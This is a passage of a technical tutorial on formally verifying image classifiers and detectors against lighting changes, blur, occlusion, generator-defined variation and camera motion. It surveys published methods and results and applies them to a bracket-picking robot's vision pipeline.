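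*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) compares uniform brightness shifts with independent changes to each pixel. It tests a prototype Airbus network that sorts 32-by-32 grey images taken from a taxiing aircraft into aircraft, vehicle, person and nothing. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Marabou proved robustness to every uniform brightness shift of up to 0.5 for 958 of 1,097 images. When each pixel could change independently by up to 0.05, it proved robustness for 235 images, found counterexamples for 325 and left 537 undecided. With a limit of 0.1, it proved robustness for only 14. The limit would have to be 0.5 for the independent changes to include all the brightness shifts.

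Haze shows a similar gap. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists six speed-limit signs on which independent pixel changes of 0.002 to 0.010 were enough to change the label. The same signs withstood haze levels of 0.225 to 0.830, on a scale where 1 hides the sign completely. The norm ball can also mislead an engineer choosing between networks. On one sign, two networks had the same pixel threshold, but one tolerated twice as much haze as the other.

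To model a cloud or a dirty lens, the verifier should vary a few physical quantities rather than use a norm ball, which is still the right set for an attacker who can edit pixels directly.

### Brightness, contrast and haze

Elboher and colleagues define the two most common lighting changes as

$$\text{brightness: } x_i' = x_i + b,\;\; |b| \le \beta \qquad\qquad \text{contrast: } x_i' = \mu + c\,(x_i - \mu),\;\; |c - 1| \le \gamma.$$

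Here $x_i$ is an original pixel value and $\mu$ is a fixed grey value, 0.2585 in their tests. As in Kouvaros and Lomuscio's method, each formula becomes an extra linear layer in front of the network. The brightness layer takes one extra input, $b$, and adds it to every pixel. The contrast layer has $c$ as its only input and the differences $x_i - \mu$ as its weights, so the engineer has to build a new layer for each photograph.

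Brightness is easy to combine with sensor noise because the layer stays linear even when the original pixels vary a little. With contrast, the layer would no longer be linear, because $c$ would multiply a varying pixel. On its own, contrast was no harder for Marabou to verify than brightness. Marabou verified 839 of 1,145 images for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 241 for $\gamma = 0.9$, the widest range, where it left only three undecided.

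In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) put similar layers for hue, saturation and lightness in front of a network. The new inputs form a small box, so any verifier that accepts norm balls can be applied to the extended network. Uneven lighting fits the same scheme. A lamp to one side of the tray brightens the near edge more than the far one. A bias field describes this by multiplying each pixel by a smooth function of its position, for example $x'_{uv} = x_{uv}\,(1 + a_0 + a_1 u + a_2 v)$, which is linear in the three unknown coefficients for a given photograph.

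Paterson and colleagues model haze by mixing every pixel with a fog colour $f$:

$$x_i' = (1 - \varepsilon)\,x_i + \varepsilon f, \qquad 0 \le \varepsilon \le p.$$

The haze is equally dense everywhere, which suits a tray under a camera better than a road, where distant objects fade first. The verification covered only haze, while contrast and blur were tested. In the tests, signs with one speed limit seemed almost immune to haze because the image is a plain colour at $\varepsilon = 1$, and both convolutional networks happened to classify that colour as that speed limit. A proof for such a sign would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the network can still recognise the sign through the haze.

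"Robust to brightness" can mean very different things depending on the range. Luo and colleagues tested shifts of 1 and 2 grey levels. *VerifIoU* (2024) used shifts of up to 0.02 on runway images, which is about 5 levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) covers 80% to 120% of the original brightness for driving networks, and its proofs take less than a second. Elboher and colleagues' limit of 0.5 is about 128 levels. A passing cloud changes the image by far more than 2 levels, so a proof for that range is of little use for the skylight.

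One way to avoid choosing an arbitrary limit is to search for the largest range that the verifier can prove. A network that is robust up to some $\beta$ is also robust up to any smaller value, and a counterexample for some $\beta$ is still valid for any larger one. Elboher and colleagues used this to trace the boundary between success and failure on a grid of brightness and noise levels, and deduced 59% of the answers without calling the verifier.

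Large shifts create a problem that the formulas ignore. Cameras can't store values above the maximum, so a bright pixel saturates. With a shift of 0.5, every pixel that started above 0.5 ends up above 1. The set then contains impossible images and leaves out the real ones with saturated patches. Two ReLUs per pixel repair this exactly:

$$\text{clip}(z) = \text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(z - 1).$$

Only pixels that can reach a limit need them.

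With a single parameter, careful testing is almost as good as a proof. Paterson and colleagues found the haze threshold for 30 images using both formal verification and a search by testing, and the two methods agreed on every image. Proofs become more valuable when several parameters vary together, because testing every combination of 100 values for each of five parameters would take ten billion images.

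### Blur

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The grid of weights is called a kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, let the weights depend linearly on a strength $z$ between 0 and 1. For a camera that shakes diagonally over three pixels, the kernel is

$$K(z) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & \tfrac{z}{3} \\ 0 & 1 - \tfrac{2z}{3} & 0 \\ \tfrac{z}{3} & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = B + zA.$$

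At $z = 0$ the image is unchanged, and at $z = 1$ each pixel is the plain average of three. A pixel of value 200 with diagonal neighbours 80 and 110 becomes $200 - 70z$, which falls to 130 at full strength. Convolving an image $I$ with a kernel is a linear operation, so

$$I * K(z) = I * B + z\,(I * A).$$

The engineer computes the two convolutions on the right once and puts the results into an extra layer whose only input is $z$. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the range of $z$.

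Brückner and Lomuscio tested this on small digit classifiers, on convolutional networks from earlier verification contests, and on a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10. For the ResNet-18, they used 50 correctly classified images. When $z$ could rise to 0.2, the verifier Venus verified between 44 and 47 of them for each kernel. The table gives the number verified when $z$ could rise to 1.

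| Change | 3×3 kernel | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur (equal weights) | 32 | 22 | 14 | 10 |
| Motion blur, 0° | 42 | 30 | 24 | 19 |
| Motion blur, 45° | 40 | 26 | 21 | 17 |
| Motion blur, 90° | 42 | 34 | 21 | 17 |
| Motion blur, 135° | 35 | 23 | 19 | 21 |
| Sharpening | 46 | 43 | 40 | 40 |

Venus found a counterexample for every remaining image, so the low numbers are due to the network's fragility rather than a weakness in the verifier. They are also less alarming than they look, because a 9-pixel streak covers more than a quarter of the width of these 32-pixel-wide images. The direction of shake mattered a great deal for the digit classifiers. With the largest kernel at full strength, Venus proved 36 of 45 cases at 90° but only 13 at 135°.

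An earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed (2022) lets each pixel vary independently between the smallest and largest values in its neighbourhood, which covers every blur kernel of a given size. When Brückner and Lomuscio ran it with 3×3 neighbourhoods on their four groups of networks, Venus proved none of the 197 cases and found counterexamples for 196. In such a counterexample, each pixel can copy a different neighbour, which real lens blur does not do. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the older method attempts a more general guarantee.

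The linear kernels also miss some realistic blurs. Changing $z$ changes the strength of a streak of fixed length, whereas a gentler shake produces a shorter streak. At half strength, a 9-pixel motion kernel gives the centre pixel a weight of 10/18 and each of the other eight 1/18, which produces a sharp picture with a faint smear over it. No value of $z$ produces a real 5-pixel shake, which has five weights of 1/5. Brückner and Lomuscio's method also works with several parameters, so an engineer can mix kernels of different lengths, each with its own weight.

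### The convex hull of images

Uniform haze and the one-parameter blurs have the same geometry. Each set is a straight line between the original image and one altered image. The convex hull extends this to any number of altered images. Luo and colleagues define it for a photograph $X_0$ and altered versions $X_1, \dots, X_n$ as

$$\mathcal{X} = \Big\{ \sum_{i=0}^{n} \alpha_i X_i \;:\; \alpha_i \ge 0,\; \sum_{i=0}^{n} \alpha_i = 1 \Big\}.$$

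The verifier's unknowns are the weights $\alpha_i$. The hull is attractive because the engineer supplies pictures instead of formulas, and the pictures can come from a camera, a simulator or an image generator.

Because the weights sum to one, the hull of an original image, a darker copy and a blurred copy contains an image with half the darkening and half the blur, but not one with both changes at full strength. That image has to be supplied as a fourth picture. The hull of all four contains every combination of the two changes, provided that the image depends linearly on each change while the other is held fixed.

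Luo and colleagues claim that the hull "perfectly captures" the whole range of brightness and contrast shifts. That is true as long as no pixel saturates, but their own test images include clipping at 0 and 255. A case with two pixels is enough to show the problem:

| Image | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of −2 | 98 | 252 |
| Original | 100 | 254 |
| Shift of +2 | 102 | 255 |
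| Shift of +1 (the image to be covered) | 101 | 255 |

Only the +2 image has 255 in the second pixel. A weighted average can therefore reach 255 only by giving that image all the weight, which makes the first pixel 102 instead of 101. So the image with a shift of +1 lies outside the hull, although the hull is supposed to cover every shift from −2 to +2.

In this case, a weight of 2/3 on the +2 image and 1/3 on the original brings both pixels within a third of a grey level of their correct values, but the error grows in proportion to the range of shifts. For shifts of up to 40 levels, a weighted average that matches the unsaturated pixels exactly can be 10 levels off on the saturated ones. The engineer can add an image for every whole-number shift when the range is small, but the brightness layer with clipping is the better choice for large ranges.

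Occlusion causes a more serious problem. Suppose one altered image shows a person on the left of a patch of tarmac, and another shows the same person on the right. The tarmac has a grey value of 200 and the person's clothes have 60. Averaging the two images gives 130 in both places, which produces two transparent figures. The middle of the averaged image is still 200, whereas a photograph of the person standing there would have 60.

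Luo and colleagues built hulls of this kind from cut-out pictures of people, vehicles and equipment, placed at random around an aircraft, with two to four altered images per hull. Their samples from such a hull show objects in varying shades of grey. If the objects don't overlap, only the supplied images contain a solid object, and a few ordinary runs of the pipeline could check those. The proof otherwise covers only faded mixtures, which look more like dirt on the lens than like a person. A high verified rate over such hulls is therefore weak evidence of how the pipeline handles people standing anywhere else. The same ghosting appears when the aircraft or the camera moves, and Luo and colleagues exclude both cases.

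Luo and Liu kept the same definition in 2026. Running a network on images drawn from such a hull can't show that the hull leaves out real images, though it can show that the network fails on the modelled ones.

For an opaque object of unknown appearance, a box restricted to a patch is a better description. Each pixel in the patch can take any value independently of the others, because the object could look like anything, and the rest of the image stays fixed. A 12-by-12 patch in a 64-by-64 colour crop has 432 free values and 2,809 possible positions, each of which needs its own query. Together the queries cover every object that fits inside the patch, whatever its colour or texture. Specialised verifiers for occlusion also exist, including OccRob from 2023, which Brückner and Lomuscio mention.

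### Sets defined by an image generator

Rain on a window or oil on a bracket has no short formula. A generative model can learn such variation from photographs. Its encoder $e$ compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent vector, and its decoder $d$ turns a latent vector back into an image. Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (2023), define three kinds of input set among the latent vectors:

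- A segment joins the latent vectors of two images: $e(x_1) + \alpha\,(e(x_2) - e(x_1))$ with $0 \le \alpha \le 1$.
- An axis set varies one coordinate of $e(x)$ by up to $\varepsilon$, after training has tied that coordinate to one attribute, such as the viewing angle.
- A region varies all coordinates of $e(x)$ by up to $\varepsilon$ at once.

Halfway along a segment, a good decoder draws a single head at an intermediate angle, where an average of pixels would show two.

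The obvious way to verify such a set is to put the decoder in front of the network and analyse the two as one. Hanspal and Lomuscio tried this on 100 segments for a classifier of 64-by-64 face photographs. The verifier proved 61 segments with a small decoder, but with the largest decoder, which produced the most realistic images, it proved none and left 58 undecided.

Their alternative leaves the decoder out of the proof. They attach an invertible layer that maps features from an intermediate layer of the network to latent vectors. The verifier runs this invertible layer backwards to turn the latent set into a set of features, then analyses only the network's remaining layers. On the same classifier, it proved between 88 and 99 of the 100 segments, depending on where they cut the network, and each proof took less than three seconds on average. For a ResNet-18 that recognises traffic signs,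 it proved 94 to 96.

These figures don't show that the network is more robust than the decoder-based tests suggested, because the sets differ. The network's own early layers now help define what counts as a variation. The set also may not contain the real variations, as Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge. They checked this by generating images at intermediate poses, encoding them and measuring their distance from the segment. Most were close, but a segment has no width, so an image close to it is still outside it, and the proof is certain to cover only the two end images. Regions do have width, but verification succeeded only up to $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and at that size for fewer than 10% of the queries.

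Counterexamples also need to be checked as decoded images, because the decoder doesn't exactly reverse the encoder. After decoding, the classifier still misclassified only 34% of the counterexamples for faces, compared with 85% for traffic signs. A short gradient search starting from each failed counterexample raised these shares to 100% and 92%.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods required the generator to be piecewise linear, and extends verification to generators with curved activation functions. It also describes how a person can diagnose a counterexample by looking at the image. A plausible image points to a fault in the network, while a garbled one points to a fault in the generator, which may need more training data. A successful proof provides no such image to inspect, and Hanspal and Lomuscio warn that if the decoder never produces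 a certain variation, verification may wrongly suggest that the network is unaffected by it.

Generators offer richer variation than any formula, but a proof based on one covers only the images it can produce. A generator trained without photographs of oily brackets will probably not produce one, in which case the proof does not cover oil. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same objection to two earlier methods, ApproxLine and GCERT, whose generators need enough training images that show the relevant change. It instead describes the change in words, using a model trained on both images and text. The uncertainty is then presumably whether the words match the images. Luo and colleagues object that generators bias the result and are hard to control, but a hull built from generated images inherits the same bias.

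### Choosing a set and checking it

To choose the input set for the bracket-picking robot, the engineer should first photograph the bracket in its tray with the robot's own camera, changing one thing at a time, for example by dimming the lamp, shaking the mount or misting the lens. These photographs show how large the changes are and provide test cases that weren't generated by a formula. The engineer then chooses the set with the fewest unknowns that might fit the photographs.

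| Physical change | Input set | Unknowns | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp dims or brightens | Contrast with $\mu = 0$, plus clipping | 1 | Reflections that move |
| Lamp stands to one side | Bias field | 3 or more | Shadows with hard edges |
| Camera shakes | Mixture of motion kernels | 1 per kernel | Other directions and lengths |
| Thin, even mist | Haze | 1 | Mist that thickens with distance |
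| Unknown solid object | Free patch, one query per position | 432 for 12×12 pixels | Larger objects |
| Rain, oil, complex stains | Latent set | 1 for a segment, dozens or more for a region | Whatever the generator cannot draw |

Each change must be modelled at the point in the pipeline where it occurs. Blur and glare happen in the camera, before the code crops and shrinks the image. If the code shrinks a 640-pixel crop to 64 pixels, a 10-pixel streak in the camera image is one pixel long when it reaches the network. For convex hulls, Luo and colleagues require every supplied image to go through the same resizing and colour normalisation as the network's real input.

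The next step is to measure how far each real photograph $x$ lies from the set. For a convex hull, this distance is

$$r(x) = \min_{\alpha}\; \max_j \Big| x_j - \sum_i \alpha_i X_{i,j} \Big| \qquad \text{with } \alpha_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i \alpha_i = 1,$$

where $j$ runs over the pixel values. A linear program finds it quickly. For sets with a few parameters, the engineer searches for the parameter values that fit best. In the clipping example, $r$ is a third of a grey level. For the person standing between the two supplied positions it is at least 140 levels, so this check would expose the ghosting at once. The bracket must not move between photographs, or the check will measure the movement instead of the lighting.

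Real photographs contain sensor noise, so $r$ is never exactly zero. If it is small, the engineer can pad the set with a norm ball that lets every pixel vary by a little more than the largest $r$ observed. The padding has to stay small. In Elboher and colleagues' tests, adding independent noise of 0.05, about 13 grey levels, to a brightness range of 0.1 cut the number of proved images from 1,073 to 194. If the photographs need that much padding, the set describes the change badly and the engineer should choose another set.

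After fixing the padding, the engineer counts how many new photographs fall outside the padded set. If none of 300 falls outside, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of photographs taken under the same conditions would. This bound holds only if the photographs are independent, which consecutive video frames are not. It also doesn't cover conditions that nobody photographed, such as low winter sun through the skylight.

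Finally, the engineer should look at random images from the set. If most look impossible, a narrower set will be easier to verify and lose little coverage of real conditions.

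## Describing motion of the camera or the object

The input sets for lighting and blur assume that the camera and the bracket stay still. If somebody knocks the camera's mount, every pixel shows a slightly different point of the scene, and the pixel's new value depends on what is at that point.

### Why motion is harder than lighting

A pixel's value changes linearly with brightness, but not with motion. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) follow one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign while the camera turns by 10°. The pixel goes from black to white to grey as different parts of the sign pass across it.

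How far a point shifts in the image also depends on its depth. Suppose the top of the bracket is 500 mm from the camera and the floor of the tray is 550 mm away. With the earlier focal length of 800 pixels, moving the camera 10 mm sideways shifts the top of the bracket by 16 pixels but the floor by only 14.5. Along one side of the bracket, a strip of floor that was hidden comes into view. The original photograph doesn't show that strip, so no formula can compute its appearance from the photograph alone.

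If software computes a pixel from a single ray of light, the pixel's value jumps when the ray crosses the bracket's edge and hits the floor instead. A real pixel averages the light over its width, so its value changes steeply but continuously.

Most methods write each pixel as a function of the motion parameters, such as an angle or a distance, and enclose that function between linear bounds over a small range of motion. A verifier then checks the network for all images within the bounds. If the bounds are too loose, the method splits the range of motion.

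### An edge that moves by a fraction of a pixel

Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show how this works. The scene is dark on the left (grey value 50) and bright on the right (200). The edge starts in the middle of the left pixel and moves to the right by $s$ pixels, with $0 \le s \le 1$. Each pixel averages the light it receives, so their values are

$$L(s) = \begin{cases} 125 - 150s & s \le \tfrac12 \\ 50 & s \ge \tfrac12 \end{cases} \qquad\quad R(s) = \begin{cases} 200 & s \le \tfrac12 \\ 275 - 150s & s \ge \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

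Both functions have a kink at $s = \tfrac12$, where the edge crosses from one pixel into the other. The contrast $R - L$ is 75 at both ends of the range and 150 in the middle, so the edge is always visible.

Plain intervals lose this fact. They put $L$ between 50 and 125 and $R$ between 125 and 200, which allows an image where both pixels equal 125 and the edge has vanished. A network that needs the edge could fail on that image, although no movement produces it. Linear bounds in $s$ do better:

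$$87.5 - 75s \;\le\; L \;\le\; 125 - 75s, \qquad\quad 200 - 75s \;\le\; R \;\le\; 237.5 - 75s.$$

Subtracting them cancels $s$ and gives a contrast between 75 and 150, which is exactly right.

The bounds on each pixel are still loose, since they allow $R$ to be 237.5 at $s = 0$, where its true value is 200. Splitting the range at $s = \tfrac12$ makes them exact. In a real photograph, different pixels have kinks at different values of $s$, so no single split removes them all, but splitting the range into smaller parts tightens the bounds.

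The verifier must accept bounds that share a parameter. A tool that accepts only boxes can still handle such bounds if the two lines are parallel, as they are here. The engineer writes $R = 218.75 - 75s + 18.75e$, where $e$ is an extra input between −1 and 1, and adds this formula in front of the network as a linear layer. Each pixel gets its own $e$, while all pixels share $s$.

### Rotating and shifting flat photographs

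Early work applied transformations to the image instead of modelling camera motion. Semantify-NN, Mohapatra and colleagues' method of putting extra layers in front of a network, also covers rotation. DeepG, published by Balunović and colleagues in 2019, derives linear bounds on pixel values from the parameters of a rotation, shift or change of scale, and accounts for interpolation between pixels. Batten and colleagues tightened these bounds in 2024 by using several line segments per pixel instead of one line.

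Verifiers were slow for a long time. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel et al., 2022) introduced a GPU verifier that ran 60 to 42,600 times as fast as earlier ones, which made it practical to train networks to be provably robust to geometric transformations.

All of these methods handle affine changes, which keep parallel lines parallel. Tilting the camera makes the sides of the tray converge in the photograph, which no rotation, shift or scaling of the photograph can reproduce.

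### Moving the camera in front of a flat scene

Durand works at Joby Aviation, an aircraft company, and his co-authors include Kouvaros and Lomuscio, who verified the digit classifier in 2018. Their method covers perspective for scenes that are flat, such as a road marking, a traffic sign or a runway. Two photographs of the same plane from different positions differ by a homography, a map that sends straight lines to straight lines but need not keep them parallel. In matrix form it is

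$$\mathbf{H} = \mathbf{K}\left(\mathbf{R} - \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbf{t}\,\mathbf{n}^{\top}\right)\mathbf{K}^{-1}.$$

The matrix $\mathbf{K}$ contains the focal length and image centre, $\mathbf{R}$ and $\mathbf{t}$ describe how the camera turned and moved, and $\mathbf{n}$ and $d$ give the direction and distance of the plane. The method finds the value of each pixel in the new image by mapping it back to a position in the original photograph and interpolating between the four surrounding pixels.

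Without translation, $\mathbf{t}$ is zero and the plane drops out of the formula. Pure rotation about the camera's optical centre therefore works for scenes of any shape. If the camera yaws (turns sideways) by $\psi$, the formulas that Durand and colleagues derive simplify to

$$u_0 = c_x + F\tan(\alpha + \psi), \qquad v_0 = c_y + (v - c_y)\,\frac{\cos\alpha}{\cos(\alpha + \psi)}.$$

Here $(u, v)$ is the pixel in the new image, $(u_0, v_0)$ is the matching position in the original, and $\alpha = \arctan\big((u - c_x)/F\big)$ is the pixel's horizontal angle from the centre of view. For the camera above the tray, a yaw of 1° moves the centre of the image by 14 pixels and a point 400 pixels to the side of it by 17.6 pixels.

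The bounds rely on the pixel's position changing continuously with the yaw angle, but the tangent grows without limit as $\alpha + \psi$ approaches 90°, where the pixel's line of sight is at right angles to the original view. In the tests, this happened only at yaw angles of 72° or more. For a yaw of a few degrees, the position changes smoothly, and the pixel's value changes with the angle at a rate of at most $\Lambda$, called a Lipschitz constant. To compute $\Lambda$, the method checks a few candidate angles, such as the two ends of the range, to find where the position changes fastest, and combines that rate with the steepest slope of the interpolated photograph.

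The method first evaluates the pixel at sample points and fits a line to them. The line may be wrong between the samples, so the method then searches for the largest violation. If $J(\kappa)$ is the amount by which the pixel exceeds the line at parameter value $\kappa$, then between any two values $\kappa_1 < \kappa_2$

$$J(\kappa) \;\le\; \tfrac12\big[\,J(\kappa_1) + J(\kappa_2) + \Lambda\,(\kappa_2 - \kappa_1)\,\big].$$

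For the right-hand pixel in the edge example, the line through the values at $s = 0$ and $s = 1$ is $200 - 75s$. The violation is zero at both ends and changes by at most 75 per pixel of movement, so it is at most 37.5. Raising the line by 37.5 gives $237.5 - 75s$, the upper bound used above. When the formula gives a bound well above the largest violation found so far, the method splits the interval and repeats the calculation.

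If the constant $\Lambda$ is too small, the search can stop before it finds the largest violation, and the resulting bound may be unsound. According to the errata to the homography paper, the code for Batten and colleagues' earlier method left the slope of the fitted line out of this constant; the correction dates from April 2026. The code that computes the input set therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the verifier.

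Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images from each dataset, varying one motion parameter at a time. They modified Venus to take the bounds as input. The table gives the percentage of images proved robust for a small fully connected digit network and the smallest of three CIFAR-10 networks.

| Motion | Range | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 |
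| Pitch | 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 |
| Yaw | 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 |
| Forwards | 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 |

Proofs succeed most often for roll and sideways motion, probably because these reduce here to affine changes, which are common in training data. For digits, the share of cases proved under yaw falls from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and zero at 10°. No cases were proved for a traffic-sign network, but 178 of its 600 cases ran out of time. Filling the empty borders with reflected image content instead of black made no difference for that network.

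The meaning of these ranges depends on assumptions about the camera and the scene. The competition images come without camera data, so Durand and colleagues chose the focal lengths themselves. Their critical angles imply a field of view of about 36°, so 5° of yaw shifts the image by about an eighth of its width, a large movement. The translation formulas also treat the picture as a view across level ground towards the horizon. That suits a runway but not an upright sign, which should shift in the image when the camera moves sideways but shears in these tests. The formulas use the distance moved divided by the camera's height, so the 1 m range is of little use for judging a camera half a metre above a tray.

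Unproved cases aren't all failures either, because each pixel can still vary freely between its two lines.

Computing the bounds took an average of 42 seconds for the digits and 31 minutes for CIFAR-10, while verification took 8 and 41 seconds respectively. For traffic signs, the bounds took 5 minutes and verification took 89 minutes. The comparison with Batten and colleagues' method used in-plane rotation because it is the only kind both methods handle. For 5° rotations on CIFAR-10, the new implementation took 99 seconds per image instead of 910. At 20°, it took only 40% less time, and its bounds were about 7% tighter.

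The case closest to real use is a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible, using images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Only 16% of the test images were provably robust to translations of 10 cm, and 1% to rotations of 1°. The 16% is surprisingly low, because moving 10 cm hardly changes the view of a runway hundreds of metres away. The method's loose bounds may partly explain it. In the competition tests, the search for violations stopped at an accuracy of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which can loosen every pixel's bound by two or three grey levels, and the runway network had not been trained to tolerate even that.

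For the bracket, the flat-scene assumption is tolerable if the camera barely moves. A sideways movement of 1 mm shifts the top of the bracket by 1.6 pixels and the tray floor by 1.45, so treating everything as level with the top misplaces the floor by 0.15 pixels. At an edge with a contrast of 150 grey levels, that is an error of 22 levels in the camera image, but only about 2 after a tenfold reduction to the network's input size. A little padding covers this smaller error. At 10 mm the error is ten times as large, and the method also omits the strip of floor that the movement reveals.

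### Scenes with known depth

A laser scanner or depth camera can supply the missing distances. Hu, Liu and Zhao used such data in *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023). Their method projects a dense point cloud, a large set of coloured 3D points, into the image. It partitions the projection finely enough to cover every pixel, then bounds the pixel values with linear programming. The scene can have any shape, as long as the cloud is dense enough to leave no holes.

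The method was evaluated on MetaRoom, a dataset made for this purpose, and its paper describes it as sound and complete. Since the pixel bounds are relaxations, the completeness presumably depends on splitting the motion range. The method needed less computation than randomised smoothing when the movements were small. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (2023) and *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) apply randomised smoothing to camera motion, but its guarantees hold only with high probability.

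### Reconstructed 3D scenes

The most general approach starts from a full 3D model and bounds every step of the program that turns it into an image. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this for Gaussian splats, a type of scene model learned from photographs. The scene consists of up to several hundred thousand fuzzy coloured blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. To draw a pixel, the renderer projects the blobs onto the image, computes each one's opacity there, sorts them by depth and blends their colours from front to back.

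Sorting is the awkward step because a small camera movement may change which blob is in front. *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper by the same group, gives an example with two white blobs of opacity 0.8 and 0.5. Their depths vary together, so the second is always one unit behind the first, but the ranges of the two depths overlap. The true brightness is always $0.8 + (1 - 0.8) \times 0.5 = 0.9$. An analysis that considers each position in the sorted list separately allows either blob in either position, so it gives a range from 0.6 to 1.2, which includes values brighter than white. *Abstract Rendering* avoids this by skipping the sorting and checking which blob in each pair is in front. The difference in depth here is always exactly one, so their order never changes and the bound is exact.

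Long, narrow blobs cause a different problem, because the opacity formula uses the inverse of a matrix that describes the blob's shape, and for these blobs the inverse is very sensitive to small changes in the matrix. In one case from Li and colleagues, a matrix entry known to within 0.004 could lie anywhere between 38 and 52 after inversion. Retraining the scene with a penalty on thin blobs made the image bounds much tighter.

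Ji and colleagues extended the approach to neural radiance fields (NeRFs). A NeRF is a network that returns the colour and opacity at any point in space, and the renderer samples it along the ray through each pixel. Because the order of the samples along a ray is fixed, the colours can be added up in a way that gives tighter bounds. In an example with five samples, this method bounded the brightness between 0.826 and 0.926, while the standard formula gave 0.780 to 1.029. Random sampling found values from 0.831 to 0.922.

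The bounds on whole images are much looser than in these examples. For a toy bulldozer and camera shifts of 10 cm, Li and colleagues split the range into 20 parts and took 45 minutes to bound an image of 80 by 80 pixels. The average gap between a pixel's upper and lower colour was 0.85, compared with 0.31 in sampled images, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart. In 10 of their 13 tests, the widest gap reached 1.73, which means the bounds allowed at least one pixel to take any colour.

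An older method by Habeeb and colleagues, developed to verify camera-based autonomous systems, computes bounds on images of scenes made of triangles, but it handles only translations. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, it took about twice as long as the newer method on a scene with trees and around 15 times as long on another scene, but its average gaps were two to five times smaller for movements of 2 to 3 cm.

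Useful proofs about networks therefore require dividing the motion into tiny pieces. Ji and colleagues moved the camera in a full circle around an aircraft at a distance of 40 m and asked whether a CIFAR-10 classifier always recognises it. They divided the circle into 62,832 pieces of about 0.006° each, or 4 mm of camera travel.

| Object and model | Pieces | Correct in samples (%) | Proved (%) | Hours |
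|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, splats | 62,832 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 19 |
| Car, splats | 62,832 | 96.3 | 76.7 | 15 |
| Truck, splats | 62,832 | 71.8 | 31.9 | 16 |
| Aircraft, NeRF | 3,142 | 25.6 | 22.8 | 1.6 |
| Car, NeRF | 3,142 | 75.9 | 42.1 | 2.0 |

The pieces join up, so the first row covers every camera angle in about three quarters of the circle, rather than neighbourhoods around chosen photographs. But the camera's height and distance are fixed. If both could also vary, with 100 pieces each, verification would take more than 20 years at the same rate of roughly one second per piece.

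A test of pose estimation used straight camera movements of 1 to 20 m, again split into small pieces. The estimated position stayed within 20% of the truth for 22% to 70% of the pieces. The bracket is half a metre away, so a 20% error would be 100 mm, while the grasp tolerates 2 mm sideways. The group also verified an object detector, but checked only that it reported some box with enough confidence.

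All these proofs apply to the reconstructed scene, and Ji and colleagues list its accuracy as an assumption. This is a strong assumption. Their reported signal-to-noise ratios correspond to typical errors of 10 to 15 grey levels per pixel for the three splat models in the classifier test, and about 30 for a real garden scene. Padding the input set by that much would probably make most of the proofs fail, as it did for Elboher and colleagues' brightness shifts. The splats also have the same colour from every direction, so the model can't reproduce how highlights on a shiny metal bracket move with the camera.

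### How much motion the proofs cover

| Method | Scenes | Motion covered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepG; Batten and colleagues | Flat images | Rotation, shift and scaling of the photograph; up to 20° of rotation in the speed comparison |
| Durand and colleagues | Flat scenes, or any scene if the camera only rotates | 5° or 100 cm for competition networks, 1° or 10 cm for the runway |
| Hu, Liu and Zhao | Known depth (point cloud) | Small camera movements |
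| Habeeb and colleagues | Triangle meshes | 1 to 3 cm in the comparison, no rotation |
| Li and colleagues | Reconstructed (splats) | Image bounds only, up to 17° or 1,000 cm in parts |
| Ji and colleagues | Reconstructed (splats, NeRF) | 360° at fixed height and distance, or up to 2,000 cm in a straight line, in small pieces |

When the bracket moves instead of the camera, the background stays still, so warping the whole photograph gives the wrong image. For a flat bracket, the engineer can warp only its own pixels and paste them over a photograph of the empty tray. In a splat scene, the engineer can shift the bracket's blobs, as Li and colleagues did when they moved two trees by up to 1 m. Shadows need separate treatment in both cases.

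The camera and the bracket move by very different amounts. A camera bolted above the tray might shake by 0.1° and half a millimetre, which moves the image by one or two pixels, and a verifier can cover that range in a few pieces. The bracket can lie at any angle and anywhere in the tray. Dividing a full turn into pieces of 0.1° gives 3,600 pieces, and multiplying by the 40,000 positions spaced 1 mm apart in a tray 20 cm square gives 144 million. The crop removes most of the positions from this count because the detector's box follows the bracket, but only if the detector places the box correctly.

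## Verifying the detector and the crop that follows it

The detector above the tray receives the whole camera image and returns a list of boxes. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, a confidence score, and a score for each class of object, such as "bracket" or "bolt". Unlike a classifier's label, this output is hardly ever exactly the same for two images, because the edges of the boxes shift by a fraction of a pixel whenever the light changes. The list can also change in length or order. Before verifying anything, the engineer has to define which of these changes matter.

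### Properties of a correct detection

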